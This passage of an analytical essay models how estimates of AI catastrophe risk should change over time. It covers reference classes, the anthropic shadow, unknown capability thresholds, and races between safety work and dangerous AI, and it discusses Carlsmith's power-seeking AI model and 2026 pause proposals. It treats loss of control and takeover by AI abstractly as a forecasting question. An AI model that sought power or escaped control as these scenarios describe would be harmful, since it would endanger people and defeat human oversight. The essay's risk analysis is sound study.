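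Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that this matters less than one might expect. In an alternative model, researchers have to complete several steps in sequence, and success in the early years is almost impossible. After a few decades, the two models' estimates for the next trial agreed within a factor of two, because by then all but one of the steps might already have been complete. This argument is reasonable for a forecaster who cannot tell how far AI has progressed, but someone who can see that this year's systems are much more capable than last year's should not treat the two years as equivalent trials.

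### No comparable cases

A more basic objection is that AI catastrophe has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Car insurers, for example, have the accident records of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that forecasters of extinction by AI have instead used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from other forecasts is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no forecast has a single correct reference class.

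They also think good forecasters can't earn trust on this question by being right about other questions. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing from the scores.

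The years since 2022 without a catastrophe also do little to settle such disagreements. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%. If the yearly risk is constant, the first estimate implies a 99.84% chance of no extinction in the four years since then, and the second implies 99.98%, so both groups expected what happened.

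Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he points out that no country had left the euro by 2015, but that a Greek exit would still have belonged to broader classes of events, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such events are far less unusual than extinction by AI. A reader commenting below their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it.

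The objection is strongest against the starting estimate. Forecasters must choose a and b before they have any record, and after only five quiet years that choice still determines most of the answer. Kerman notes in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that the influence of such choices is most conspicuous for rare events. But the objection is much weaker against the update. A quiet period cannot make high rates more credible relative to low ones, whatever rates a forecaster considers possible, and the forecaster needs only AI's own record to work out how far the credences should shift.

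Some people propose a reference class of technologies that were once feared but turned out to be safe. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a LessWrong post, attributes this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The post objects that the sample includes only technologies already known to be safe, so it cannot show how often feared technologies are dangerous.

### Whether survivors can learn from survival

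One might similarly suspect that humanity's survival so far is worthless as evidence, because nobody can ever observe that humanity has died out. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the part of history that no observer could find in their own past. They wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the argument would also apply to extinction by AI.

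In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the proportion with an eruption is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1 in 11, or 9%. Survivors who took the frequency in their own past as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on historical records for events that are certain to cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already argued that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security" about events that would destroy it.

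If they are right, the forecaster who began at 50% per decade has no reason to lower that estimate to 40% after five years without extinction.

Thomas (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had other evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill knows everything about the Earth's history that Jack knows. She would have survived a fatal eruption on Earth, so the shadow does not affect her, and she can treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about how often eruptions happen, so he should reach the same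 estimate.

Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to base-rate neglect, which means considering new evidence without asking how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose that in eleven periods there was one eruption, which humanity survived, and that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. (Q is still 0.1.) Given that humanity survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But humanity was 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the two effects favour 1 in 11, which matches the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1.

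The argument for the shadow often relies on an analogy with a fishing net. If the net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence of how many small ones there are. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people still exist after many generations is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and it would be a mistake to take this fact for granted before looking at the record.

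Thomas makes the same criticism of *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which uses the age of the human species to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. He says that surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this evidence might be worthless if intelligent observers need that long to develop. Thomas replies that reaching this stage is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

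Their estimate deliberately excludes risks that humans create, so those 200,000 years don't show that AI is safe. The record for AI is also much weaker evidence. Five years without a catastrophe are only 1.4 times as likely if there is no risk as they are if the risk is 50% per decade.

Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should match their credence in an event to its known chance, and he acknowledges that other philosophers will dispute this. Some would apply the rule to an imaginary earlier state, in which a person doesn't yet know which person in the world they are. Learning who they are then favours histories with fewer people, and therefore earlier extinction. This version of the doomsday argument would raise the estimated risk, but it would do so for Jill as much as for Jack, so it doesn't support the claim that survivors in particular must ignore their survival.

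Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a broader criticism of the tradition of anthropic reasoning that Bostrom popularised. He argues that its corrections for selection are not specific to observers, and that treating them as special bypasses established probability methods.

Thomas's case seems stronger, but the dispute matters less for AI than it might appear because it mainly concerns events that nobody would survive. Under Ćirković and colleagues' formula, if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a disaster and P were still 0.5, the past frequency would be too low by only about 6%. The absence of an AI disaster that kills a million people is therefore close to ordinary evidence on either view.

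Even for extinction, a fixed-deadline estimate would still fall over time, because a catastrophe can no longer happen in the years that have passed. The shadow would only prevent forecasters from learning about the rate. After five quiet years, the forecaster who began at 50% would put the risk by the original deadline at 33%, instead of the 25% they would reach by learning from those years. The forecaster who began at 10% would put it at 5.3% instead of 5.0%.

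## When danger depends on an unknown capability threshold

The urn and the gamma distribution describe a danger that is present every year at some unknown rate. AI may instead be harmless up to some level of ability, called its capability threshold, and dangerous above it. People may not know where the threshold is until an AI system has passed it. A record without accidents then suggests that the threshold is above the abilities of the systems built so far, but not how far above.

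### The doctor and the rising doses

Alexander's essay is mainly about dangers of this kind. In its example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction if nothing happens.

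The argument assumes that some dose of the drug must be toxic, as even water is in large enough amounts, and that nobody knows which dose. If 500 mg proves safe, the toxic dose must be above 500 mg, but it could still be any higher dose.

Alexander admits to making the patient's mistake. Republicans claimed in 2020 and 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, but his good public performances seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander dismissed the same claim in 2024. He puts the chance that an old man develops dementia at about 4% a year, which means there was an 8% chance that the answer had changed in the two years he hadn't looked into the question.

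He recommends starting from something like an actuarial table, which lists the chance of death at each age. If a pundit predicts that Fidel Castro is about to die and Castro survives, the estimate for next year should still come from the table. One reader objected that most deaths among the old are of people in poor health, so an old man in average health has a lower risk than the table gives. That correction is fair because it relies on evidence about Castro's health, which a medical examination would also provide but a pundit's failed prediction does not.

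The AI example concerns SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to Alexander, the bill's critics said that safety advocates had worried about AIs trained with 10^23 operations (single calculations), then about 10^24, and were now worried about 10^25, even though the earlier AIs had turned out to be safe. He gives 10^25 as the bill's threshold, which is too low by a factor of ten. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It set a lower threshold, three times 10^25, for further training of a model it already covered.

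The slip does not weaken the argument, and the bill's text supports it in one respect. The bill, which never became law, would have required developers to assess before release whether each covered model could cause or materially enable harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It did not treat every model above the line as dangerous, and from 2027 a state agency could have moved the line. The doctor similarly advised checking each new dose, because the effect of the last dose does not show whether the next is safe.

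Penny Panic's warnings about dictatorship sound like the doctor's, but they lack the first premise. A dictatorship does not become more likely with each Republican term, and no number of terms makes one certain. Her failed warnings therefore count against her in a way that the doctor's do not.

Alexander's Ukraine example mixes the two cases. He says that some level of escalation would obviously start a world war, which implies a threshold, but in his arithmetic every new weapon carries the same 2% risk. The difference is small at first but grows. If the threshold were certain to lie within the next fifty steps, with each equally likely, and all earlier steps had been safe, the risk would be 2% at the first step, 2.1% at the fourth and 9% at the fortieth.

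### The hope function

The doctor is sure that a lethal dose exists, but forecasters of AI risk are less sure that a threshold is near, and this doubt moves the estimate in the other direction. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) calculated the combined effect for someone searching a desk for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers.

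For AI, steps in capability take the place of the drawers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the threshold lies in the next eight steps, 10% for each, and a 20% chance that it lies further off or does not exist. This is like having ten equally likely places for the threshold, eight inside those steps and two outside. Four safe steps rule out four places and leave six. The next step is one of the six, so its risk has risen from 10% to 16.7%. Four of the six are among the original eight steps, so the chance that the threshold lies in those eight has fallen from 80% to 66.7%.

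In general, if the range has n steps, the initial chance that it contains the threshold is L, and i steps have been safe, then:

chance that the next step crosses the threshold = L ÷ (n − iL)

chance that any remaining step in the range does = (n − i)L ÷ (n − iL)

Falk and colleagues call these the short-term and long-term hope functions. They also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one again. For her, both chances fall with each unsuccessful search. The equivalent belief about AI is 80% credence that every step carries the same one-in-eight risk and 20% credence that no step carries any. Someone with this belief is learning about a constant rate.

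| Safe steps so far | Unknown threshold: risk of the next step | Unknown threshold: chance it is in the range | Constant risk: risk of the next step | Constant risk: chance the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 77.8% | 9.7% | 77.8% |
| 4 | **16.7%** | **66.7%** | 8.8% | 70.1% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.6% | 61.1% |

After seven safe steps, two people who started with the same estimates disagree by more than a factor of four about the risk of the eighth. Neither has made an error, because they disagree about whether AI development is like opening a new drawer each time or like opening a drawer at random, possibly one already opened.

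The rise to 16.7% is consistent with the 10% that the fifth step had at the start, because the chance of reaching that step safely was only 60%, and 60% of 16.7% is 10%. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Graham Greene story in which six guests take turns to pull Christmas crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, each place in the queue carries a one in twelve risk before anyone pulls. The risk rises only for a guest who has watched others pull safely, to one in eleven after one safe pull and one in seven after five.

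The long-term chance falls only if there was doubt to begin with. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and he remains certain after finding five of them empty. Alexander is nearly as confident that AI will be dangerous at some level of technology. But someone can be sure that a threshold exists without being sure that it lies in the next eight steps.

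Falk and colleagues add that a searcher might overlook a letter in an open drawer. Similarly, AI could pass a threshold without anyone noticing, because it could become able to cause a disaster without causing one. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a crossing in the first four steps would have been noticed by now. After four apparently safe steps, the risk that the next step crosses the threshold is 12.5%, lower than if any earlier crossing would certainly have been noticed, but there is also a 25% chance that AI has already crossed it.

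### What students made of the puzzle

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and a matching problem about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students at an American university and at high schools. Each student answered one question about the long-term chance and one about the short-term chance. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. Thirty-five students correctly answered that the long-term chance falls and 27 that the short-term chance rises, but only 12 got both right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers.

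About two-thirds of the answers kept a probability fixed that should have changed. Some students kept the long-term chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one wrote. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 percentage points from the long-term chance for each empty one. Applied to AI after four safe steps, the first method gives a 20% risk for the next step, which is too high. The second gives a 10% risk for the next step and 40% for the rest of the range, both too low.

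The students seem to have treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its size, and not as a measure of what they knew. All of them had studied some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they overapplied the lesson that a run of heads is no evidence about the next coin toss. The drawers are different, because finding one empty is evidence about what the others contain.

A later student solved the problem by imagining two extra places outside the desk. The researchers used this idea in a new version of the problem with ten drawers, two of them locked, and 18 of 54 students solved it. In another group of 109 students, 44% solved the long-term question and 67% solved the short-term one. Yet none of these 163 students could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure.

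All the problems involved something the searcher wanted to find. Falk and colleagues note that people might reason differently about dangers that follow the same mathematics, such as Russian roulette or a cancer returning within five years.

### Progress as the clock

A drug does not become more dangerous while it sits in the cupboard. If AI is dangerous only above some level of capability, the relevant clock is progress in capability, and the calendar matters only through the speed of that progress:

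hazard per year = hazard per step × steps per year

For the forecaster who has seen four safe steps out of eight, the risk of crossing the threshold in the coming year depends on how far AI advances. The risk is 8.3% if AI advances half a step, 16.7% if it advances one step, and 33.3% if it advances two. If developers stop entirely, the risk that year is zero.

The forecaster also learns nothing about where the threshold is during a pause. After five years without progress, the next step still carries a 16.7% risk. Lowering that figure because those years passed safely would be like treating days when a patient took no drug as evidence that the next dose is safe. But the estimated risk by a fixed deadline should fall, because developers will take fewer steps before then. With four years left and one step a year, the forecaster's estimate is 66.7%. If developers stop for two of those years,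 only two steps remain and the estimate is 33.3%.

Faster progress has the opposite effect. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, this length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. If each doubling counts as one step, eight steps now take 32 months instead of 56. A forecaster who learned this should expect the danger sooner, even without new information about the threshold.

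It isn't obvious how to measure a step. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay suggests time, computing power or the amount of training data, and points out that the mathematics is the same once a forecaster has picked one. Epoch AI explains that each trial in the researcher-year version of Davidson's model is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. No trials would therefore accumulate if research stopped.

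However, the computing power used to train a model and the model's ability can diverge. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms make the same amount of computing power about three times as effective each year. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is therefore much more capable than one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Regulators would have to keep lowering a legal limit on operations for it to match a fixed threshold in ability.

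Developers can also make AI more capable without training a larger model, by giving it tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. OpenAI found that accuracy on coding problems kept rising when its o1 model thought for up to a hundred times longer than normal. A ban on larger training runs would therefore slow the growth in capability but not stop it. And if AI has already passed the threshold unnoticed, even a complete pause in development would leave the dangerous system in use.

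Another of Alexander's readers doubts that the threshold is fixed. The reader argues that if many people have practiced using AIs trained on 10^26 operations to stop misuse, they can probably stop an AI trained on 10^27. On this view, slower progress helps both by delaying each step and by giving defenders time to raise the threshold. A second reader replies that this assumes the weaker AIs are trustworthy and that their owners, who may be at war with one another, will cooperate.

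### If progress slows around 2030

The speed of progress may change foreseeably. 80,000 Hours argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while the computing power and labour devoted to AI are growing fastest, which is now, and that this growth cannot last much beyond 2030. It therefore rejects the common assumption that AGI is about as likely to arrive in one five-year period as in the next.

Total computing power for AI is tripling each year. Part of that growth has come from switching factories from phone chips to AI chips. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Once they take up all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's output could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With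 chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year instead of the current 200%.

Electricity and staff could also run short. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would use 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing that fast for long. If growth in both computing power and research staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

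80,000 Hours therefore expects the period between about 2028 and 2032 to be decisive. In those years, AI may become good enough at AI research, or profitable enough, to keep progress going. If it doesn't, the yearly chance of reaching that point "decreases substantially".

80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario in which AGI arrives in the next few years, 30% to a medium one in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2030 and 2030 ends without AGI, the other two become equally likely, and the chance of AGI before 2036 falls from 70% to 50%.

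The change in the yearly chance of AGI is less clear. Seen from 2026, it drops from ten percentage points a year in the fast period to six in the medium one. But someone who reaches 2031 without AGI can rule out the fast scenario, and the chance in each of the next five years is then about 13%, compared with 12% a year until then. If the fast scenario ends in 2029 instead, the yearly chance does fall, from 16% to 11%. 80,000 Hours warns that its scenario probabilities can move by 25 points from one day to the next, so they cannot settle whether the yearly chance rises or falls. The expected slowdown lowers it, while the effect that Falk and colleagues described raises it, and the two may roughly cancel out over the early 2030s.

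The same conflict appears in the eight-step example. After four safe steps, the next one carries a 16.7% risk, which is higher than the first step's. But if a step now takes three years, the risk over the coming year is only 5.6%, which is lower than the first year's.

The slowdown may not come when expected. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI were earning trillions of dollars, its developers could afford to pay two or three times as much for electricity, and TSMC could invest far more than the $150 billion it has spent over the past five years. Researchers have also found a new source of progress every year or two. For example, they began training models to reason just as the gains from larger models seemed to be fading. The argument for a peak is stronger for growth in computing power, where the physical limits are easiest to see, than for the arrival of AGI.

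These figures concern the arrival of AGI, not a catastrophe, so 2030 could pass without a catastrophe for two different reasons. AI progress might have stalled, in which case we would have seen few new capabilities and learned little about where the danger begins, but further advances would come slowly. Or AI might have advanced far beyond its present abilities without a disaster. That would be real evidence against a threshold in the range it had crossed, though the next advance could still carry more risk than any before it. A forecaster in 2031 would need to know which had happened before changing a risk estimate.

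### Whether a repeated warning can fail

If a safe increase in dose never refutes the doctor's warning, it is hard to see what could. One reader of Astral Codex Ten compared warnings about AGI to the Bible's line that nobody knows the day or the hour, and called them unfalsifiable. Another asked how high a dose the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless.

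A third reader gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks it equally likely on each of the next thousand days. One quiet day changes almost nothing, but after 990 quiet days the person should be only 50% sure that it will happen at all. A similar reply used Castro's lifespan as an example. If he had lived to 110, that would barely have affected the hypothesis that he was mortal, but if he had lived to 150, people would have had to consider alternatives. No actuarial table exists for a new drug or for AI, so forecasters have to write down their own probability distribution before any evidence comes in.

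Once they have done so, anyone can score the warnings. Suppose an observer thinks a forecaster who warns of danger and a sceptic who says there is none are equally likely to be right. The table shows how much credence the observer should still give the forecaster if every step is safe.

| The forecaster's warning | After four safe steps | After eight safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk at every step | 48% | 46% |
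| 80% chance of a threshold somewhere in the eight steps | 38% | 17% |
| 98% risk at every step | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

Alexander's lesson is therefore slightly too strong. A cautious warning that comes to nothing counts against the person who gave it, but only a little, as Alexander's own arithmetic for Ukraine implies. The patient mistakenly treated three warnings of "maybe" as predictions of certain death. A critic of the essay conceded something similar about AI when asked for an example of a prediction of AI danger that had proved false, saying they did not know where to find one.

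Scoring also reveals when a forecaster keeps moving the range. After eight safe steps, the forecaster in the second row might announce an 80% chance that the threshold lies in the next eight. That is legitimate if the original forecast placed most of its remaining 20% there. But the first eight failures still count in the score, and if the next eight steps are also safe, the observer's credence should fall to about 4%.

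The method works slowly for small risks, as the first row shows. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that exposing exaggeration takes an enormous number of forecasts applies here too. The method does not work at all for a warning that AI will "eventually" be dangerous, with no probability or range of capability, because no number of safe steps would count against it.

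## When safety work must finish before dangerous AI arrives

In every example so far, years without a catastrophe have either lowered the chance of one by a fixed date or left it unchanged. Passing time can also raise that chance if people need to finish something before a deadline. Warnings about AI often describe such a deadline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and write that companies are "not on track to align" it. A SAR is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

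### A known arrival date

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive exactly ten years from now and will cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are ready. Hazard rates can describe good events too, so suppose the completion of the safeguards has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year. If the safeguards are unfinished with u years left, the chance that they will still be unfinished when the AI arrives is e^(−0.1u).

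With ten years left, that chance is 37%. If the work is still unfinished, the chance rises to 61% with five years left and 90% with one year left. In those nine years, nobody has learned anything about AI or how hard the work is, only that the work is unfinished and less time remains. Someone who kept the estimate at 37% while waiting for new evidence would be more than 50 percentage points too low with one year left.

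The formula for fixed deadlines doesn't rule out such a rise, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the hazard of a catastrophe at every future date. Here, the danger on the arrival date depends on whether the safeguards are finished by then.

The rise is also consistent with conservation of expected evidence. Over the first five years there is a 39% chance that someone completes the safeguards, which would cut the estimate to zero, and a 61% chance that nobody does, which would raise it to 61%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 37%, the same as the starting estimate.

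A forecaster who is unsure of the completion rate should raise the estimate further, because slow progress suggests that the problem is hard. If the rate follows the gamma distribution from the earlier examples, with an average of 0.1 and a = 1, the estimate is 50% with ten years left, 75% with five and 95% with one.

### When nobody knows either date

In reality, the arrival date of dangerous AI is uncertain too. Suppose it arrives at a constant rate a and the safeguards at a constant rate s. The chance that neither has arrived after u years is e^(−(a+s)u), so the chance that the danger comes first is:

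P(danger first) = ∫a × e^(−(a+s)u) du from 0 to ∞ = a ÷ (a + s)

If both rates are 0.1, the chance that safeguards arrive before dangerous AI is 50%. If five years pass and neither has arrived, it is still 50%, because the calculation uses the same two rates. The good news that dangerous AI has not arrived exactly offsets the bad news that safeguards have not.

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which the outcome depends on which event happens first. A patient in a cancer study who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. With a deadline, the risk estimate again falls as time passes. The chance that dangerous AI arrives first and within ten years is 43% at the start. If neither event has happened after five years, the chance that dangerous AI arrives first in the remaining five is 32%.

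Without a deadline, the estimate can move either way when the rates vary. If p is the chance that the danger comes first, then while neither event has happened:

rate of change of p = s × p − a × (1 − p)

The first term is how much p rises because the safeguards have not arrived, and the second is how much it falls because the AI has not arrived. Either rate can be large while the other is small, so choosing the two rates suitably can make p rise or fall at any speed. An estimate of which event comes first can therefore follow any path between 0 and 1, as Moss proved.

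The table gives four examples. In the last two, one rate is 0.05 for five years and 0.3 from then on, while the other stays at 0.1.

| | Danger first, seen at the start | After five years with neither |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in exactly ten years | 37% | 61% |
| Both rates constant | 50% | 50% |
| AI's rate jumps after five years | 53% | 75% |
| Safeguards' rate jumps after five years | 47% | 25% |

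If AI development is a race between danger and safety, the direction an estimate should drift therefore depends on which rate the forecaster expects to grow. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research has reason to expect a to grow, but s might grow too. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution during the speed-up. If both rates grow by the same factor, p doesn't change, and the race ends sooner.

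### Adding a race to Carlsmith's model

A modeller with a background in health economics, who posts as Froolow, tried to put numbers on this race in an entry to a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The entry starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Froolow compares this to a hurdles race with one runner, in which the only question is whether the runner finishes. Carlsmith's model doesn't include time, so it cannot represent someone solving the problem before dangerous AI arrives.

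Froolow's version simulates which of three outcomes happens first. One is catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which follows Carlsmith's steps. Another is a complete solution to alignment, after which that risk is zero. The third is any other disaster that would prevent both of these, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate misuse of AI. Each step now has a duration as well as a probability. The model runs thousands of simulations, drawing the durations from a survey of the AI risk community that Froolow conducted in 2022, and counts how often each outcome happens first.

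The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. If the model uses only those dates, the solution always comes a few years too late. But the answers varied widely, and about 20% of respondents put the solution before the catastrophe. When the model used the full range of dates, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps at their survey averages in both versions, so the fall comes from the change in how the model handles dates.

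Froolow acknowledges that it overstates the good news a little, because some of the lost probability went to other disasters. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, and assumes that calendar time limits progress towards it, when the limit might be money or expertise. Froolow took respondents who gave no date for a solution to mean that one was impossible. Nate Soares raised a different objection to Carlsmith's original structure, which making the model depend on time does not answer. That structure requires six things to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Soares thinks catastrophe is the default unless several things go right.

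The model may also double-count safety progress. The idea for the race came from Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022), which noted that many estimates of doom already implicitly account for safety work. Froolow tried to avoid double counting by reserving Carlsmith's alignment step for the case where alignment turns out to be trivially easy. But if respondents had already lowered their probabilities because they expected researchers to make progress, the model counted that progress twice.

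Apart Research made a simpler calculation. It drew the date of a solution from a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, compared it with a Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI, and found a 59% chance that the solution would come first. The curve was only an illustration, and the 2037 date came from a London gathering of fourteen people, only a few of whom had a date in mind. One commenter suggested using records of how long comparable research projects had taken.

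The curve shows how such a forecast changes as time passes. If alignment is still unsolved at the start of 2027, the part of the curve before then no longer applies, and the median moves to 2039. The chance of a solution during 2027 is then about 3%. Someone who believed both this curve and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 would be almost certain that the safeguards will be late.

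### What safety progress does to the estimate

Real safety work has visible stages, so forecasters can track its progress as well as whether it is finished. Suppose the safeguards need five breakthroughs, one after another, each taking two years on average. If dangerous AI is ten years away, the chance that the safeguards will be late is 44%. The next table shows the estimate five years later.

| Breakthroughs made with five years left | Chance that the safeguards are late |
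|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 29% |
| Unknown, but fewer than 5 | 49% |

A forecaster who can watch the work should raise the risk estimate if the work is behind schedule and lower it if the work is ahead. A forecaster who knows only that the work is unfinished should raise the estimate slightly. The estimate rises much less here than in the first example, where it went from 37% to 61%, because nobody expected all five breakthroughs so early.

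In the single-step example, doubling the rate of safety work has the same effect as doubling the time left. With ten years left, it cuts the chance that the work finishes too late from 37% to 14%, but with one year left, it cuts that chance only from 90% to 82%. Delaying AI by a year cuts the chance by about a tenth of its value, however much time is left. Extra safety researchers are therefore most useful early, and when little time is left, a delay can help as much as doubling their output.

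### The calls to slow down in November 2026

By late 2026 people building AI were asking for such delays. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that society may need "the option to buy time". On 30 November Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to improve later ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers.

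With a year left and a completion rate of 0.1, six more weeks lower the chance of being late from 90.5% to 89.4%. Moving staff to safety work during the delay could matter more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. If this tripled the rate of safety work across the field until the AI arrived, the chance of being late would fall to 72%. But Anthropic is continuing smaller capabilities experiments, which will recover part of the lost time. And unless other companies slow down too, a company can delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over the next company. Amodei puts the gaps between the leading American companies at a few months at most.

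Amodei (2026) expects much more from a longer delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" means by at least half, the completion rate would have to be at least about 0.35 a year for two extra years to be enough, or 0.69 for one. Froolow's model implies a far lower rate, because moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 only halved the risk, a relative fall of about 1.5% for each year of delay. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about the completion rate, which nobody has measured.

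Amodei thinks the rate has changed. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine for such research. In terms of the model, s was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further, arguing that alignment research needs larger models. If that is right, a pause would halt progress on safety as well as progress toward dangerous AI, and so gain nothing. Commenters disputed that alignment research needs larger models.

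Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, wants developers to slow down now so that they have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping will matter most. If a company's research secrets can be stolen, halting its own work will not halt the danger, so in this argument security has an earlier deadline than alignment. The subtitle of Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, gives a reason to pause later instead: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

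A pause of fixed length also makes the estimate change as time passes. Suppose a and s are both 0.1 and governments halt AI development for two years while safety work continues. The chance that the danger comes first immediately drops from 50% to 41%. If the work is still unfinished after a year, the estimate rises to 45%, and it returns to 50% if the work is unfinished when the pause ends. The pause was still worthwhile because it gave the safeguards an 18% chance of being finished before development resumed. But people who announce a lower risk at the start of a pause should expect to raise their estimate as the pause runs out, unless the work is finished.

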